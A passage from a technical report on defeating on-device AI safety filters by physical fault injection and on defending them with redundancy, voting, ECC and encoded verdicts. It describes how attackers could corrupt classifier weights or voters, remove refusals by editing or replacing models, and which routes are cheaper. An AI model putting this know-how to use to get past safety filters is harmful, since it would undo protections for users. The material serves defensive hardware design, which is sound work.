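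These methods used reinforcement learning and a statistical model, not agents built on language models. The boards did not run neural networks. Hossain and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already had a working connection to the chip's power supply. Automation can therefore save time after someone has opened and wired up a device, but this study does not show that it makes the preparation easier.

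How long the search takes also depends on what the attacker can observe. If an object detector reports a confidence score, software can measure whether a glitch brought the score closer to the threshold. A phone with a nudity filter shows only whether the picture was blurred, so the same search would probably take longer.

### Cheaper ways around a filter

Most people who want to get past a safety filter have easier options than physical fault injection. Some can change a setting. Guyomard and colleagues defeated SafetyCore's protection entirely in software. Horvath and colleagues point out that on a device without strong software protection, an attacker can log in and edit the weights, or replace the model with a version that no longer refuses. If the weights are public, the attacker can run an altered copy on another computer.

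Similarly, even if British law required every phone to block nude images, somebody determined to take one could use an ordinary digital camera or perhaps a phone bought abroad. A physical attack makes sense only if these alternatives are unavailable or wouldn't achieve what the attacker wants.

The case for fault injection is clearest on locked-down devices. Horvath and colleagues assume a device that runs only authenticated software, protects the stored model from changes and has its debug connections disabled. These measures block simpler attacks, but they don't stop a pulse from corrupting the weights after loading. The researchers used laboratory instruments to remove refusals, but equipment need not be a serious obstacle, since a setup costing less than $1,000 also caused faults on one of their boards.

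On a locked phone, the phone's software may be a better target than the model. The attack on the MediaTek chip used a physical fault to gain control of the software. An attacker with that control might be able to switch off a filter without corrupting any weights, and so would not need to find the right bits to corrupt. A designer who protects only the classifier could therefore leave this more practical route open.

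Physical faults also have some appeal when the attacker needs a particular device to fail. Someone who wants a drone to miss an obstacle gains nothing from a copy of its hazard detector on a laptop. Covering a security camera's lens is far easier than disturbing its chip, but the owner would see a black picture. If a fault disabled only the detector, the video would look normal and no alarm would sound.

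## Redundant copies and majority voting

Redundancy means computing the same result several times and comparing the copies, so that a fault in one does not decide the outcome. Engineers developed it for computers that had to survive random failures, so a design that works well on a satellite may give little protection against an attacker who uses an electromagnetic coil to cause faults in a phone.

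### Copies, repeats and check bits

The main forms differ in whether they only detect a fault or also correct it, and in how many faults they assume.

| Method | Detects or corrects | Faults it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication with comparison | Detects | One wrong copy out of two |
| Triple modular redundancy (TMR) | Corrects | One wrong copy out of three |
| Lockstep | Two cores detect, three can correct | One wrong core |
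| Repeated execution in time | Two runs detect, three can correct | A transient fault in one run |
| Error-correcting code (ECC), common type | Corrects one flipped bit, detects two | At most two flipped bits per word of memory |

In duplication with comparison, two copies of a circuit do the same work and a comparator checks whether their results match. A mismatch does not reveal which copy is wrong, so the device has to reset, try again or fall back on another result. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer et al., 2026) describes an encryption circuit that holds its previous value until the two copies agree. This would be a poor choice for a nudity filter because the filter could repeat its verdict on the previous picture. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour et al., 2026) reports that Tesla's self-driving computers use duplication.

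Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy and a voter, the circuit or code that compares the results and passes on the one that at least two copies produce. The device can then continue without pausing when one copy is wrong. With a larger odd number of copies, N, a majority vote tolerates (N − 1)/2 wrong copies, so five copies tolerate two.

Lockstep applies the same idea to whole processor cores. The cores run the same program in parallel, and a circuit continuously compares their outputs, in some designs after every clock cycle.

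Repeated execution runs the same computation two or three times on one piece of hardware, which saves chip area but takes longer. Flad and colleagues describe a processor that runs two copies of a program and starts a third only when their outputs differ. It performed 33% better than a version that always ran three. They also report a test of repeated program threads on an ARM processor under a neutron beam. The method caught and repaired every silent data corruption that the researchers observed, but it made the processor more likely to hang. Repetition doesn't help against a persistent fault such as a corrupted weight, which produces the same wrong score on every run.

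ECC memory protects stored data but not computations. It stores a few check bits with each word, chosen so that any two valid words differ in several bits. If one bit flips, only one valid word differs from the result by a single bit, and the memory restores that word. The common type needs 7 check bits for 32 bits of data, or 22% more memory. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the word to another wrong value without warning.

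Electromagnetic pulses can easily exceed that limit. In the experiment by Breier and colleagues, a pulse changed at least 6% of the bits in an SRAM chip without ECC. If errors at that rate were independent, about 31% of 39-bit words would contain at most one error, 27% two, and 42% three or more. The real errors came in rows, so the shares would differ, but ECC of this type could not have repaired most of the damage unless most words had no errors.

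### When a majority of three helps

In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, described TMR as two-out-of-three voting and simulated component failures on an IBM 704 to see how much it helped. The basic calculation is short. Suppose each copy gives the right result with probability R, the copies fail independently, and the voter never fails. The majority is right in two cases:

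All three copies are right: R³

Exactly two are right: 3 × R² × (1 − R)

The factor of 3 is there because any one of the three copies can be the wrong one. Adding the cases gives

R³ + 3R² − 3R³ = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99, this is 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299, or about 0.9997. The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Five copies would reduce it to about 1 in 100,000, although Flad and colleagues think using more than three often brings little practical benefit for the extra circuitry.

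The gain over a single copy is

3R² − 2R³ − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1)

For any R between 0 and 1, the first two factors are positive, so the gain is positive only when 2R − 1 is positive, that is, when R exceeds 0.5. With R = 0.4, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for one copy.

Random failures are so rare that engineers seldom have to worry about this limit, but an attack can bring R much closer to it. Suppose a device runs three copies of a filter one after another, and an attacker sends a pulse at each. The best electromagnetic success rate in the backdoor experiments described earlier was 34.3%. If each pulse has that chance of making its copy output "harmless", the majority is wrong 27.2% of the time, which is little better than a single copy. Some voltage glitches in those experiments worked 99.9% of the time, and a majority vote would be almost useless against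 an attacker with that success rate.

The independence assumption matters as much as the value of R. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if a fault in one copy does not make a fault in another more likely, and a pulse that disturbs two copies together violates this assumption. Identical copies also share the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so if the undisturbed model misses a nude photo, all three copies miss it. R is therefore the probability that a copy gives the same answer as an undisturbed copy, not the classifier's accuracy.

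### Majority or unanimity

Instead of following the majority, a safety filter could allow a picture only if every copy votes to allow it, which makes a missed detection less likely and a false alarm more likely. The table assumes independent copies and a perfect voter. It also assumes that each copy wrongly votes to allow 10% of harmful items and to block 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful items allowed | Harmless items blocked |
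|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 10% |
| Two copies, both must say "allow" | 1% | 19% |
| Three copies, majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three copies, all must say "allow" | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The majority is wrong if two or all three copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If all three copies must pass an item, a harmful item gets through only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. A harmless item gets through only when all three are right, so the filter blocks 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 of harmless items. Requiring both of two copies to pass an item lets through fewer harmful items than a majority vote of three, and uses a third fewer resources.

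At these rates, requiring unanimity to let a picture through would block too many harmless pictures for everyday phone use. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pictures, or one in 200, were harmful. The majority rule would let through one or two of the harmful pictures and block about 280 harmless ones, while unanimity would let through almost no harmful pictures but block about 2,700 harmless ones.

But under attack, the two error rates probably differ. An attacker causes wrong "allow" verdicts on chosen pictures, while the rate of wrong "block" verdicts on everybody else's pictures depends on how often the hardware fails by itself. If that were one in a million per copy, unanimity would block only about three harmless pictures in a million. An attacker with a 10% success rate per copy would need 1,000 attempts on average to get a picture through, compared with about 36 under the majority rule. Unanimity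 therefore looks clearly better for a filter whose owner wants to defeat it.

Unanimity instead helps an attacker who wants a drone to stop for a hazard that does not exist, because a false alarm from any one copy is enough. If each copy has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the attack would work 27.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% under majority voting.

The designer also has to decide whether to compare the copies' verdicts or their scores. In a two-class filter, two copies that are both wrong always give the same verdict. If faults leave one copy with a score of 0.40 and another with 0.12, both verdicts are "harmless" and comparing them does not reveal the fault. Comparing the scores would reveal it, but would also raise an alarm when one copy scores 0.97 and the other 0.96, although either score would block the picture.

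### The cost of copying a neural network

Storing three copies of every weight triples the memory the weights need. In 32-bit format, the image classifier AlexNet would grow from 242 megabytes to about 726, and VGG-16 from 522 megabytes to about 1.6 gigabytes. A text guard with seven billion INT8 weights would grow from 7 gigabytes to 21, more than the working memory of most phones.

Tripling the arithmetic also adds a lot of overhead. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites a design in which three accelerators can either share the work or all do the same task. Doing the same task took about three times as long as sharing the work and used about three times the energy. *LM-Fix* (2025), which proposes a check with less overhead for language models, calls duplication and triplication impractical for large-scale deployment because of the chip area, power and delay they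 add.

Copying only the arithmetic units or only the weights saves money but leaves the other unprotected. Three arithmetic units that read the same corrupted weight all compute the same wrong result, and three copies of each weight don't correct a fault in the multiplication that follows.

Designers can also copy only the weights that matter most. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, ranked weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's sum is 4 and one input contributed 3 of it, that input receives three-quarters of the unit's relevance. They then stored three copies of the top 1% of weights and took a majority vote whenever the model used one of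 those weights.

In their simulations with AlexNet on handwritten digits, accuracy fell by at most 2%. When they instead protected the 1% of weights with the largest values, accuracy fell below 30%. They report that their method added only 1% to the model's size. This looks slightly low, since two extra copies of 1% of the weights should add 2%, but the increase is tiny either way.

The test favored the method, however, because the simulated flips in the published algorithm hit the selected weights, which are the ones with spare copies. Every flip also changes the second-highest exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number. That bit is 1 in nearly all trained weights, so the flip shrinks the weight almost to zero. A weight of 0.5, for example, becomes about 3 × 10^−20. The algorithm never flips the top exponent bit, which would make the weight enormous.

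This matters for the 99% of weights that have no copies. Soroush and colleagues compared memory overhead at a rate of one random flip per 10,000 weights. At that rate, AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights would take about 6,000 flips, only about 60 of them in protected weights. The model could plausibly tolerate the other 5,940 if each one only erased an unimportant weight, but it could not tolerate even a few that turned unimportant weights into numbers around 10^35. A relevance score measures how much a weight contributes when its value is correct, so it is a poor guide to the damage a corrupted value can do.

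Selective protection should therefore work better in formats that limit the size of an error. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested language models whose weights are single bits, so a flip can only switch a weight between its two possible values. With one bit in ten wrong, protecting the most critical 5% of weights almost restored one model's normal accuracy. The paper treats this result as an upper limit because the simulation assumed perfect protection for weights scattered throughout the model.

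*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) points out that engineers who triplicate whole layers also need a statistically sound series of simulated faults to identify the critical layers, and then a second series to confirm that the protection works. A phone maker would presumably have to repeat both whenever it updated the model.

### An accelerator with two halves

Safe-NEureka, an accelerator for satellites, combines several of these methods. The same satellite may use AI to avoid collisions, where one wrong result could be disastrous, and to sort photos, where an occasional error does little harm. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore gave the accelerator two modes.

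The accelerator's arithmetic units are split into two halves. In performance mode, each half works on a different part of the job. In redundancy mode, both halves compute the same part, one a clock cycle behind the other, and the accelerator compares the results before writing them to memory. If they differ, it recomputes that part. The controller, which directs all the arithmetic units but takes up only about 10% of the accelerator's area, runs as three copies, with a majority vote on their outputs. ECC protects data on the way to and from memory.

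The researchers simulated 100,000 random faults, one per run, for each of two types of layer. The original accelerator, without these protections, wrote a wrong result to memory in 6.5% to 7.6% of runs. In redundancy mode, the failure rate was 0.20% to 0.25%, a reduction of about 96%. Recomputing the part corrected every error that the comparison found. Most of the remaining failures began in the voters or the ECC circuits.

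The additions increased the accelerator's area by 15%, far less than a second accelerator would have, because redundancy mode reuses half of the existing arithmetic units. But throughput fell by 48% and energy efficiency by 53% in redundancy mode, compared with 5% and 11% in performance mode.

That might be acceptable for a small safety filter. In another simulation, a compact model that detects people in pictures took 5.2 milliseconds per picture in redundancy mode, or about 190 pictures a second, and about 2.9 milliseconds in performance mode. A phone with such an accelerator could switch to redundancy mode for the nudity filter and run everything else at nearly full speed.

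This design would stop fewer of the faults described earlier than the 96% suggests. Both halves receive the same weights, so a wrong weight gives the same wrong result in both and the comparison passes. The ECC is meant to repair weights before they reach the arithmetic, but it can correct only one flipped bit in each 32-bit word, and the pulses on the Jetson AGX Thor typically flipped more than one bit in a single weight. The Safe-NEureka design was also complete but not yet manufactured at the time of these tests, so no chip had been tested with pulses.

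### Random faults and aimed ones

Soroush et al. and Tedeschi et al. both simulated faults without an attacker who looks for the weakest point. Chosen flips can do far more damage than random ones, partly because the damage depends on which bits flip, as Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Rotated Robustness*. In each of 500 trials, they randomly flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model. The model collapsed in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others.

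Liu and Chen traced some of the random collapses to single bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Because the error in the output is the error in the weight times the activation, the same flip caused about 30 times as much error there as elsewhere. An attacker who knows the model can look for such weights. They warn that existing protection for critical bits does not adequately cover the scale factors.

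Targeted bit flips can also overwhelm an ECC that handles random ones well. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects a model's most sensitive layers and stores the check bits in the least important bits of other layers. This does not increase the model's size, whereas the kind of conventional ECC used for comparison would make it about 11% larger. One version can correct four wrong bits in each group of 24 protected weights.

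When the groups consisted of neighbouring weights, 500 chosen bit flips put up to 14 wrong bits into one group and overloaded 22 groups. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos fell to 10.1%, the level of guessing. Rahaman and colleagues used a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights among different groups. The same 500 flips then put no more than three wrong bits into any group, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

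Scattering did not protect a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The code repaired every group, but it covered only 10% of the weights, and bit flips in the other 90% kept accuracy at 1.5%. The tests with random errors could not have revealed this weakness, because they rested on the assumption that errors would strike only the protected layers.

A real pulse tends to corrupt neighbouring bits together, so scattering should help against a small burst. In the largest burst on the Thor, for example, most of the 112 affected weights would land in different groups. Scattering would not help enough if a pulse changed 6% of all the bits in a layer. Each group has 96 protected data bits, so about six of them would be wrong on average, and the code can correct only four. Rahaman and colleagues also describe a stronger code that corrects up to 12 wrong bits, but it needs almost two check bits for every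 bit it protects.

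## Whether a single voter is a weak point

Three copies of a filter produce three verdicts, but the phone can only do one thing with the picture. A voter reduces the three verdicts to one, and the calculations so far have assumed that it never fails. Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone can defeat the whole system. The argument that a single voter is such a part runs as follows:

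1. Every copy's verdict passes through the same voter.
2. Nothing after the voter corrects a fault at its output.
3. An attacker can find the voter and change its output.
4. An attacker can therefore get a harmful picture past the filter without disturbing any of the copies.

The design determines whether all verdicts pass through one voter and whether anything checks its output. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can locate the voter and inject a fault into it, and there is less evidence on this.

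### Three correct votes and a wrong result

For a yes-or-no verdict, the voter needs only a few logic gates. Let A, B and C be the three copies' verdicts, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". The majority is

AB + BC + CA

Here AB is 1 only if A and B are both 1, and the plus sign means "or". The result is 1 if at least two copies output "block".

| A | B | C | AB | BC | CA | Normal output | Output if a fault forces it to 0 |
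|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (block) | 0 (allow) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (block) | 0 (allow) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (allow) | 0 (allow) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (allow) | 0 (allow) |

In the first row, all three copies correctly recognise a nude photo, but the phone displays it anyway. Five or seven copies would not help, because the fault comes after the vote.

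The voter masks some of its own faults. In this form, it has one gate for each pair of copies and a fourth gate that combines their outputs. If all three copies vote "block" and a fault forces one pair's gate to 0, the other two pairs still produce the right result, so a single fault can unblur the picture only if it hits the fourth gate. When all three copies vote "allow", a fault that forces any of the four gates to 1 blocks a harmless picture. If the designer had used 1 for "allow" instead, a fault in any of the four gates could let a harmful picture through. Using 1 for "block" is therefore a precaution that needs no extra hardware with this type of voter.

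A phone might well run the voter in software, as a few comparisons and branches on its ordinary processor. A skipped instruction or a flipped register bit could then have the same effect as a fault in the last gate of a hardware voter.

### The formula with an imperfect voter

Let R_v be the probability that the voter works correctly. If it fails independently of the copies, and every failure gives a wrong result, the reliability of the whole system is

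R_v × (3R² − 2R³)

For R = 0.99 and R_v = 0.999, this is 0.999 × 0.999702, or about 0.9987, so the system fails about 0.13% of the time. The voter accounts for 0.10 percentage points of that, or about three-quarters of the failures, even though it is one-tenth as likely to fail as a single copy. Wrong copies account for the other 0.03 points.

This system is still much better than a single copy, which would fail 1% of the time. Redundancy stops helping only when R_v falls to 1/(3R − 2R²), which is about 0.9903 for these copies, so the voter would have to be almost as unreliable as a copy. The main drawback of a single voter is that it limits what extra copies can achieve. Even with five copies, the system would fail about 0.1% of the time.

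An attacker can choose between the voter and the copies. Suppose one pulse corrupts a copy with probability p, and an attacker sends a pulse at each of the three. If the results are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 10.4% for p = 20%. Let q be the probability of success against the voter:

- If q is 5%, the copies are the better target and the single voter gives the attacker no advantage.
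- If q is 15%, the voter is the better target, but the device is still harder to defeat than one with a single copy, where an attack would succeed 20% of the time.
- If q is 20% or more, the voter has undone all the protection that the copies provided.

So a single voter makes redundancy useless only if it is at least as easy to corrupt as one copy.

### Random strikes and aimed ones

A voter's small size protects it well against radiation, because particles strike at random. A simple voter has about 24 transistors. If each of the three copies had a million, only about one strike in 125,000 would hit the voter. A software voter is also active only briefly. *Eliminating Single Points of Failure in Software-Based Redundancy* (Ulbrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) tested the flight software of a small four-rotor helicopter. Ordinary voting took about 10 microseconds of each 9-millisecond control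 cycle, so a fault at a random moment would have about a 0.1% chance of occurring during the vote.

These odds do not apply to an attacker who aims at the voter. A small target takes longer to find and needs a more precise tool, but once the attacker has found it, its share of the chip's area no longer matters.

In *Using Voters May Lead to Secret Leakage*, Bělohoubek, Fišer and Schmidt (2019) consider a voter an ideal target, large enough to target with a laser even in chips with features below 100 nanometres. Transistors in recent chips are too small to hit individually, but a voter is a compact group of transistors that all depend on the same value.

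Phone processors are much denser than that. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, which recent phone chips exceed, a 24-transistor voter would occupy about a quarter of a square micrometre. A laser spot one micrometre wide would cover the voter and about 55 other transistors. Petryk, Kabin and colleagues (2026), in *Case Study*, expect precise single-bit laser faults to become infeasible for this reason. An imprecise attack on a voter might still work, though, because disturbing the neighbouring transistors matters only if it crashes the phone or spoils the intended result.

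Some voters are also much bigger. Processor cores in lockstep need a voter for every output bit. *Who Checks the Checker?* (Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) describes a microcontroller in which the voting logic, together with its settings and fault counters, took up about a fifth as much area as one of the three cores.

### What lasers have done to voters and protected registers

*Laser Fault Injection Attacks against Radiation Tolerant TMR Registers* (2024) describes the experiment that seems to fit the argument best. The researchers aimed a laser at shift registers (chains of storage cells that pass their bits along) from IHP, a German semiconductor institute. Each cell used triplicated flip-flops to resist radiation, but the laser still caused several kinds of transient fault.

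This is good evidence that TMR designed for space does not prevent laser faults, but weak evidence about voters, because the paper's abstract attributes the faults to the registers as a whole. A TMR register contains three flip-flops and a voter, and the flip-flops often share a clock and a data input. Light that disturbed two flip-flops, the shared wiring or the voter could produce the same wrong output. Only a fault in the voter would support the argument against single voters. If the light had corrupted two flip-flops at once, a better voter could not have corrected the output.

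Petryk's *Investigation of Sensitivity of Different Logic and Memory Cells* (2024) suggests placing small pieces of metal above the sensitive parts of such cells. In tests on another type of memory, pieces like these kept the laser from changing some of the cells. But they protect only the front of the chip, and most of the published attacks Petryk reviewed came through the back.

Bělohoubek and colleagues targeted the voter itself, but only in a circuit simulation, and they did not try to change the vote. They found that a voter under laser light draws about 1 milliampere more current, out of roughly 16, when all its inputs are 0 than when they are all 1. Someone measuring the current could therefore read the value. They also note that a voter's output tends to remain stable when a fault affects only part of it, which is slight evidence against the idea that it is easy to flip.

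In an encryption chip, this leak could reveal part of a secret key. A safety filter's verdict is not secret, since anyone looking at the screen can see whether the phone has blurred the picture. The leak might help an attacker find the voter, but the simulation did not test this.

Later work on real chips supports the physics behind the leak more than it supports the attack. In his doctoral thesis, *Testability and Physical Security*, Bělohoubek (2021) described the threat as arising especially in redundant structures such as voters, but still relied on simulation to show how severe it was. Bělohoubek and Fišer then took part in the first measurements, reported in Petryk, Dyka and colleagues (2024), *On the Influence of the Laser Illumination on the Logic Cells*. According to the summary in *Case Study*, laser light greatly increased the cells' current, by an amount that depended on their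 inputs.

*Case Study* tested whether this effect helps to recover a key from an encryption circuit. The researchers shone a laser on a multiplier rather than a voter. Their best guess at the key was 89% to 92% correct with the laser on and 91% correct with it off, so the laser made no clear difference.

Other experiments show that attackers can hit small targets with a similar role. Plin had to find the debug-access register in about 1.4 square millimetres of logic, and could set its bits with a laser even after software had locked them. Malik and colleagues used a clock glitch to disturb a comparison that resembles a voter more closely, because it turns several correct values into one decision.

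Someone with a locked phone would find this harder. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker who does not know where the target is has to try many positions and compare the chip's contents with the expected values. Plin could run test programs that reported the register's value after each pulse. A locked phone shows only whether the picture is blurred, although that is the result that matters for an attack on the voter.

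None of these experiments clearly flipped a voter's output on a real chip. Still, an attack on a voter in a simple microcontroller seems quite feasible, especially if the voter is a few lines of software. On a current phone processor, such an attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated. The protections below add little overhead compared with running a classifier three times, so a designer has little reason to depend on the attack being difficult.

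### Three voters and the problem of the last one

An obvious answer is to triplicate the voter too. Each of the three voters receives all three results and passes its verdict to one copy of the next stage. If one voter fails, the next stage has one wrong input out of three, and its own voters can correct the error. A stage works if at least two copies and at least two voters work, so its reliability is

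(3R² − 2R³) × (3R_v² − 2R_v³)

With the same values as before, the failure rate falls from 0.13% to 0.03%. The voters now contribute about three failures in a million.

Using three voters works well in the middle of a computation, where the next stage can accept three signals. At the end, it still leaves a single weak point, because something would have to vote on the three results, as Ulbrich and colleagues point out.

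### Voting on encoded values

Ulbrich and colleagues kept the single voter and made its errors detectable. In their method, Combined Redundancy, three copies still compute the result, but each copy encodes its result X before the vote:

X′ = A × X + B_X + D

A is a fixed number, usually a large prime. B_X is a signature that differs for each copy, and D is a time stamp that changes each cycle. To decode the result, the receiver subtracts the signature and time stamp, then divides by A. A remainder means the value is corrupt.

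The signature shows when the program has read the wrong copy's result, and the time stamp shows when a result is old. In a picture filter, the time stamp could therefore catch the fault described earlier, in which a model repeated its answer for the previous picture, as long as each copy stamped only newly computed results.

Suppose A is 101, the signatures are 10, 30 and 60, and D is 5. If all three copies vote "block", or 1, their encoded votes are 116, 136 and 166. The voter can compare these without decoding them, because two votes agree when they differ by exactly as much as their signatures. The first two differ by 116 − 136 = −20, which equals 10 − 30, so they agree. If the second copy voted "allow", or 0, its encoded vote would be 35 and the difference would be 81 instead of −20.

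One flipped bit changes a number by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 101, so a single flip in an encoded vote always leaves a remainder. Changing the first copy's "block" into a valid "allow" would require six particular bits to flip at once, turning 116 into 15.

A fault can still send the voter down the wrong branch even when the votes are encoded, so the voter also records the path it took. In simplified form, it adds the difference it just calculated to the winning vote and reports which copies agreed.

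Suppose the first two copies vote "block" and the third disagrees. The voter adds −20 to 116 and passes 96 to the next program. That program subtracts the −20 that agreement between these two copies should have added, gets 116 and decodes a valid "block". If a fault makes the voter skip the calculation, it passes on 116. The next program still subtracts −20, which gives 136. It then subtracts 15 and divides the resulting 121 by 101, and the remainder of 20 exposes the error.

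The researchers tested the method on the helicopter's processor, using a debugger to flip each bit of the data and address registers, one at a time, at every instruction along the tested path. With an ordinary voter, 20.8% of the data-register faults that had any effect silently produced a wrong result, as did 7.5% of those in address registers. Counting faults that had no effect, about 1.9% of all faults silently produced a wrong result. With the encoded voter, none of the 25,910 faults that had an effect produced a wrong result silently.

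The systematic test makes zero a stronger result than a random sample would give, but it covers only single bit flips in registers. Ulbrich and colleagues did not use pulses or lasers, which can change several bits or skip instructions. The record of the voter's path should catch many skipped instructions, but confirming that would need a separate test.

The encoded voter took more than seven times as long as the ordinary one, but the complete flight controller took only 7.1% longer than with plain TMR because voting is a small part of the work. The overhead would probably be smaller still for an image classifier, which does far more arithmetic before each vote.

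Their tests also found a weakness where the copies read their input. Even without counting faults in the voter, plain TMR let through 3.3% of the effective data-register faults. The faults that got through struck before the copies had read their input or after they had handed over their results. If a phone decodes a photo once and gives the result to all three copies, a wrong memory address can make all of them classify the wrong picture and agree. Decoding the photo separately for each copy would reduce this risk.

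### Overlapping protection

Rogenmoser and colleagues protect voters in hardware by overlapping two methods. Their microcontroller runs three cores in lockstep, and ECC protects the data travelling between the cores and the memory. In a design without overlap, the voter first merges the cores' outputs and an encoder then adds the check bits. If the voter outputs a wrong value, the encoder adds valid check bits to it, and the memory accepts it.

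With overlap, each core has its own encoder, and the voter works on the encoded signals, including their check bits. If the voter gets one bit wrong, the decoder at the other end corrects it. If one core's encoder fails, the other two outvote it.

To test this, the researchers simulated faults at the outputs of the voters and ECC decoders. The share of faults that made the system fail was 16.33% without overlap and 0.26% with it. All the remaining failures came from one voter output, the core's busy signal, which went to a pin of the chip with no further check.

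Even without overlap, about 82% of these faults had no effect, presumably because the program did not depend on the affected signal at that moment. A filter whose decision is a single bit would have much less of this protection, because the phone uses that bit for every picture.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 random faults of each type in each complete design. The table leaves out faults in the main memory.

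| Design | Area | Maximum clock speed | Failures, flip-flop faults | Failures, logic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.00 | 112 MHz | 12.28% | 4.70% |
| ECC memory | 1.22 | 108 MHz | 11.63% | 4.31% |
| ECC memory and three cores | 1.66 | 95 MHz | 1.86% | 0.75% |
| Full protection with overlap | 2.71 | 62 MHz | 0% | 0.12% |
| Full triplication | 3.48 | 70 MHz | 0% | 0.12% |

Overlapping protection matched full triplication with 22% less area but reduced the maximum clock speed slightly more. The paper reports that both kinds of test showed tolerance to over 99.9% of faults. The failure rate for logic faults was 0.12%, which means 99.88% were tolerated, so the claim holds for them only after rounding.

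An earlier chip from the same group suggests why protecting the cores is not enough. In a poster also titled *Who Checks the Checker?*, Rogenmoser, Wu and colleagues (2026) include results for Trikarenos, a 28-nanometre chip with three cores in lockstep. In simulation, the chip correctly handled every fault inside the cores but only 99.10% of faults across the whole chip, so all the failures began outside the cores. According to the poster, designers often leave voters and checkers unprotected.

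These designs assume single random faults, such as one particle strike. The simulations did not include deliberate attacks or simultaneous independent faults. With overlap, an attacker should have to defeat both the voter and the decoder, but the figures do not show how hard that would be with a pulse wide enough to reach both.

### From three signals to one action

Overlapping protection and full triplication left the same 0.12% of failures and had much the same weak point. Three internal signals had to share one output pin, so a voter merged them just before the pin, and nothing after the voter could correct its mistakes. A phone has the same problem where the classifier's verdict reaches the software that displays the image.

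One way to protect this last step is to keep the verdict encoded until it reaches the part that acts on it. Ulbrich and colleagues adapted the helicopter's motor controllers to decode the values themselves, which would also reveal errors on the connection. On a phone, the software that displays pictures could require an exact code for "allow" and treat every other value as "block".

Suppose "allow" is 10110100 and "block" is 01001011, which differ in all eight bits. Each copy sends its eight-bit verdict, and a separate voter for each bit position takes the majority.

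| Votes and fault | Combined result | Phone's action |
|---|---|---|
| Three "block" votes, no fault | 01001011 | Blur |
| Three "block" votes, one voter output flipped | 01001010 | Blur |
| Three "allow" votes, no fault | 10110100 | Show |
| Three "allow" votes, one voter output flipped | 10110101 | Blur |

With a one-bit verdict, the fault in the second row would have displayed a harmful picture. The eight-bit code requires an attacker to change all eight outputs, four from 0 to 1 and four from 1 to 0. A disturbance that forces every bit to the same value fails. Replacing all eight with random bits would succeed on average once in 256 attempts, or about once in 4.3 billion with a 32-bit code.

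The extra voters cause more false alarms, as the last row shows. If each voter worked correctly 99.9% of the time, voter faults would block about 0.8% of harmless pictures, compared with 0.1% for a single voter. Real hardware fails on its own so rarely that users would be unlikely to notice the extra false alarms.

The code only partly removes the single point of failure. The display software still has to compare the result with 10110100, and skipping the branch after that comparison would defeat a code of any length, as with the PIN check described earlier. Repeating the comparison in several places would force the attacker to cause several faults, but each repetition would still end in a branch that a fault could skip.

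A stronger design would make it impossible to display the picture without the copies' approval. The phone could encrypt the version meant for the screen and split the key K among the three copies using a random number s. The copies would hold K + s, K + 2s and K + 3s, and each would release its number only if it voted "allow". Any two of these numbers are enough to calculate the key, but one alone is not. For example, if K = 5 and s = 2, the numbers are 7, 9 and 11, and twice the first minus the second is 14 − 9 = 5.

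The arithmetic would then enforce the two-out-of-three rule, so there would be no voter output to flip. Skipping a later branch would only put a scrambled picture on the screen. None of these studies tested such a filter, and it would still have gaps. The classifiers need to read the original picture, so an unencrypted version has to exist in memory, and a wrong address could send it to the screen. Each copy of the classifier also uses a branch to decide whether to release its number. An attacker would have to corrupt that branch in two copies, but one fault might be enough if both run the same code on the same chip.

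Better voting also doesn't help if a fault makes the app read the filter's setting as "disabled", because the app then has no votes to count.

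## Faults that hit every copy at once

In a common-cause fault, one disturbance affects several redundant copies together. If it makes all three copies of a filter label a nude photo "harmless", even a voter that never fails will pass on the wrong verdict, because it only counts the answers it receives.

The idea comes from industrial safety. Zio (2025) cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant and warns that engineers who leave shared causes out of their calculations can grossly underestimate a risk. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on such failures, and its first guideline on modelling them also dates from 1975.

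Faults get past a comparison only if they make the copies wrong in the same way. This is much harder when the device compares many-digit scores than when it compares only yes-or-no verdicts.

### Shared clocks and supplies

Two lockstep cores that run the same instruction at the same moment are in the same electrical state. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) points out that a disturbance of the cores' shared clock or power supply can therefore cause the same error in both, which comparing them won't detect.

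Shanmugam, Liu and Schaumont (2025), in *CAPRI6*, built a chip with six copies of a small processor core. All six ran the same instruction in the same clock cycle while a glitch disturbed their clock. The researchers then read out the cores' registers. The table shows how many faults each core had when the instruction copied a value from one register to another.

| Clock glitch | Core 0 | Core 1 | Core 2 | Core 3 | Core 4 | Core 5 |
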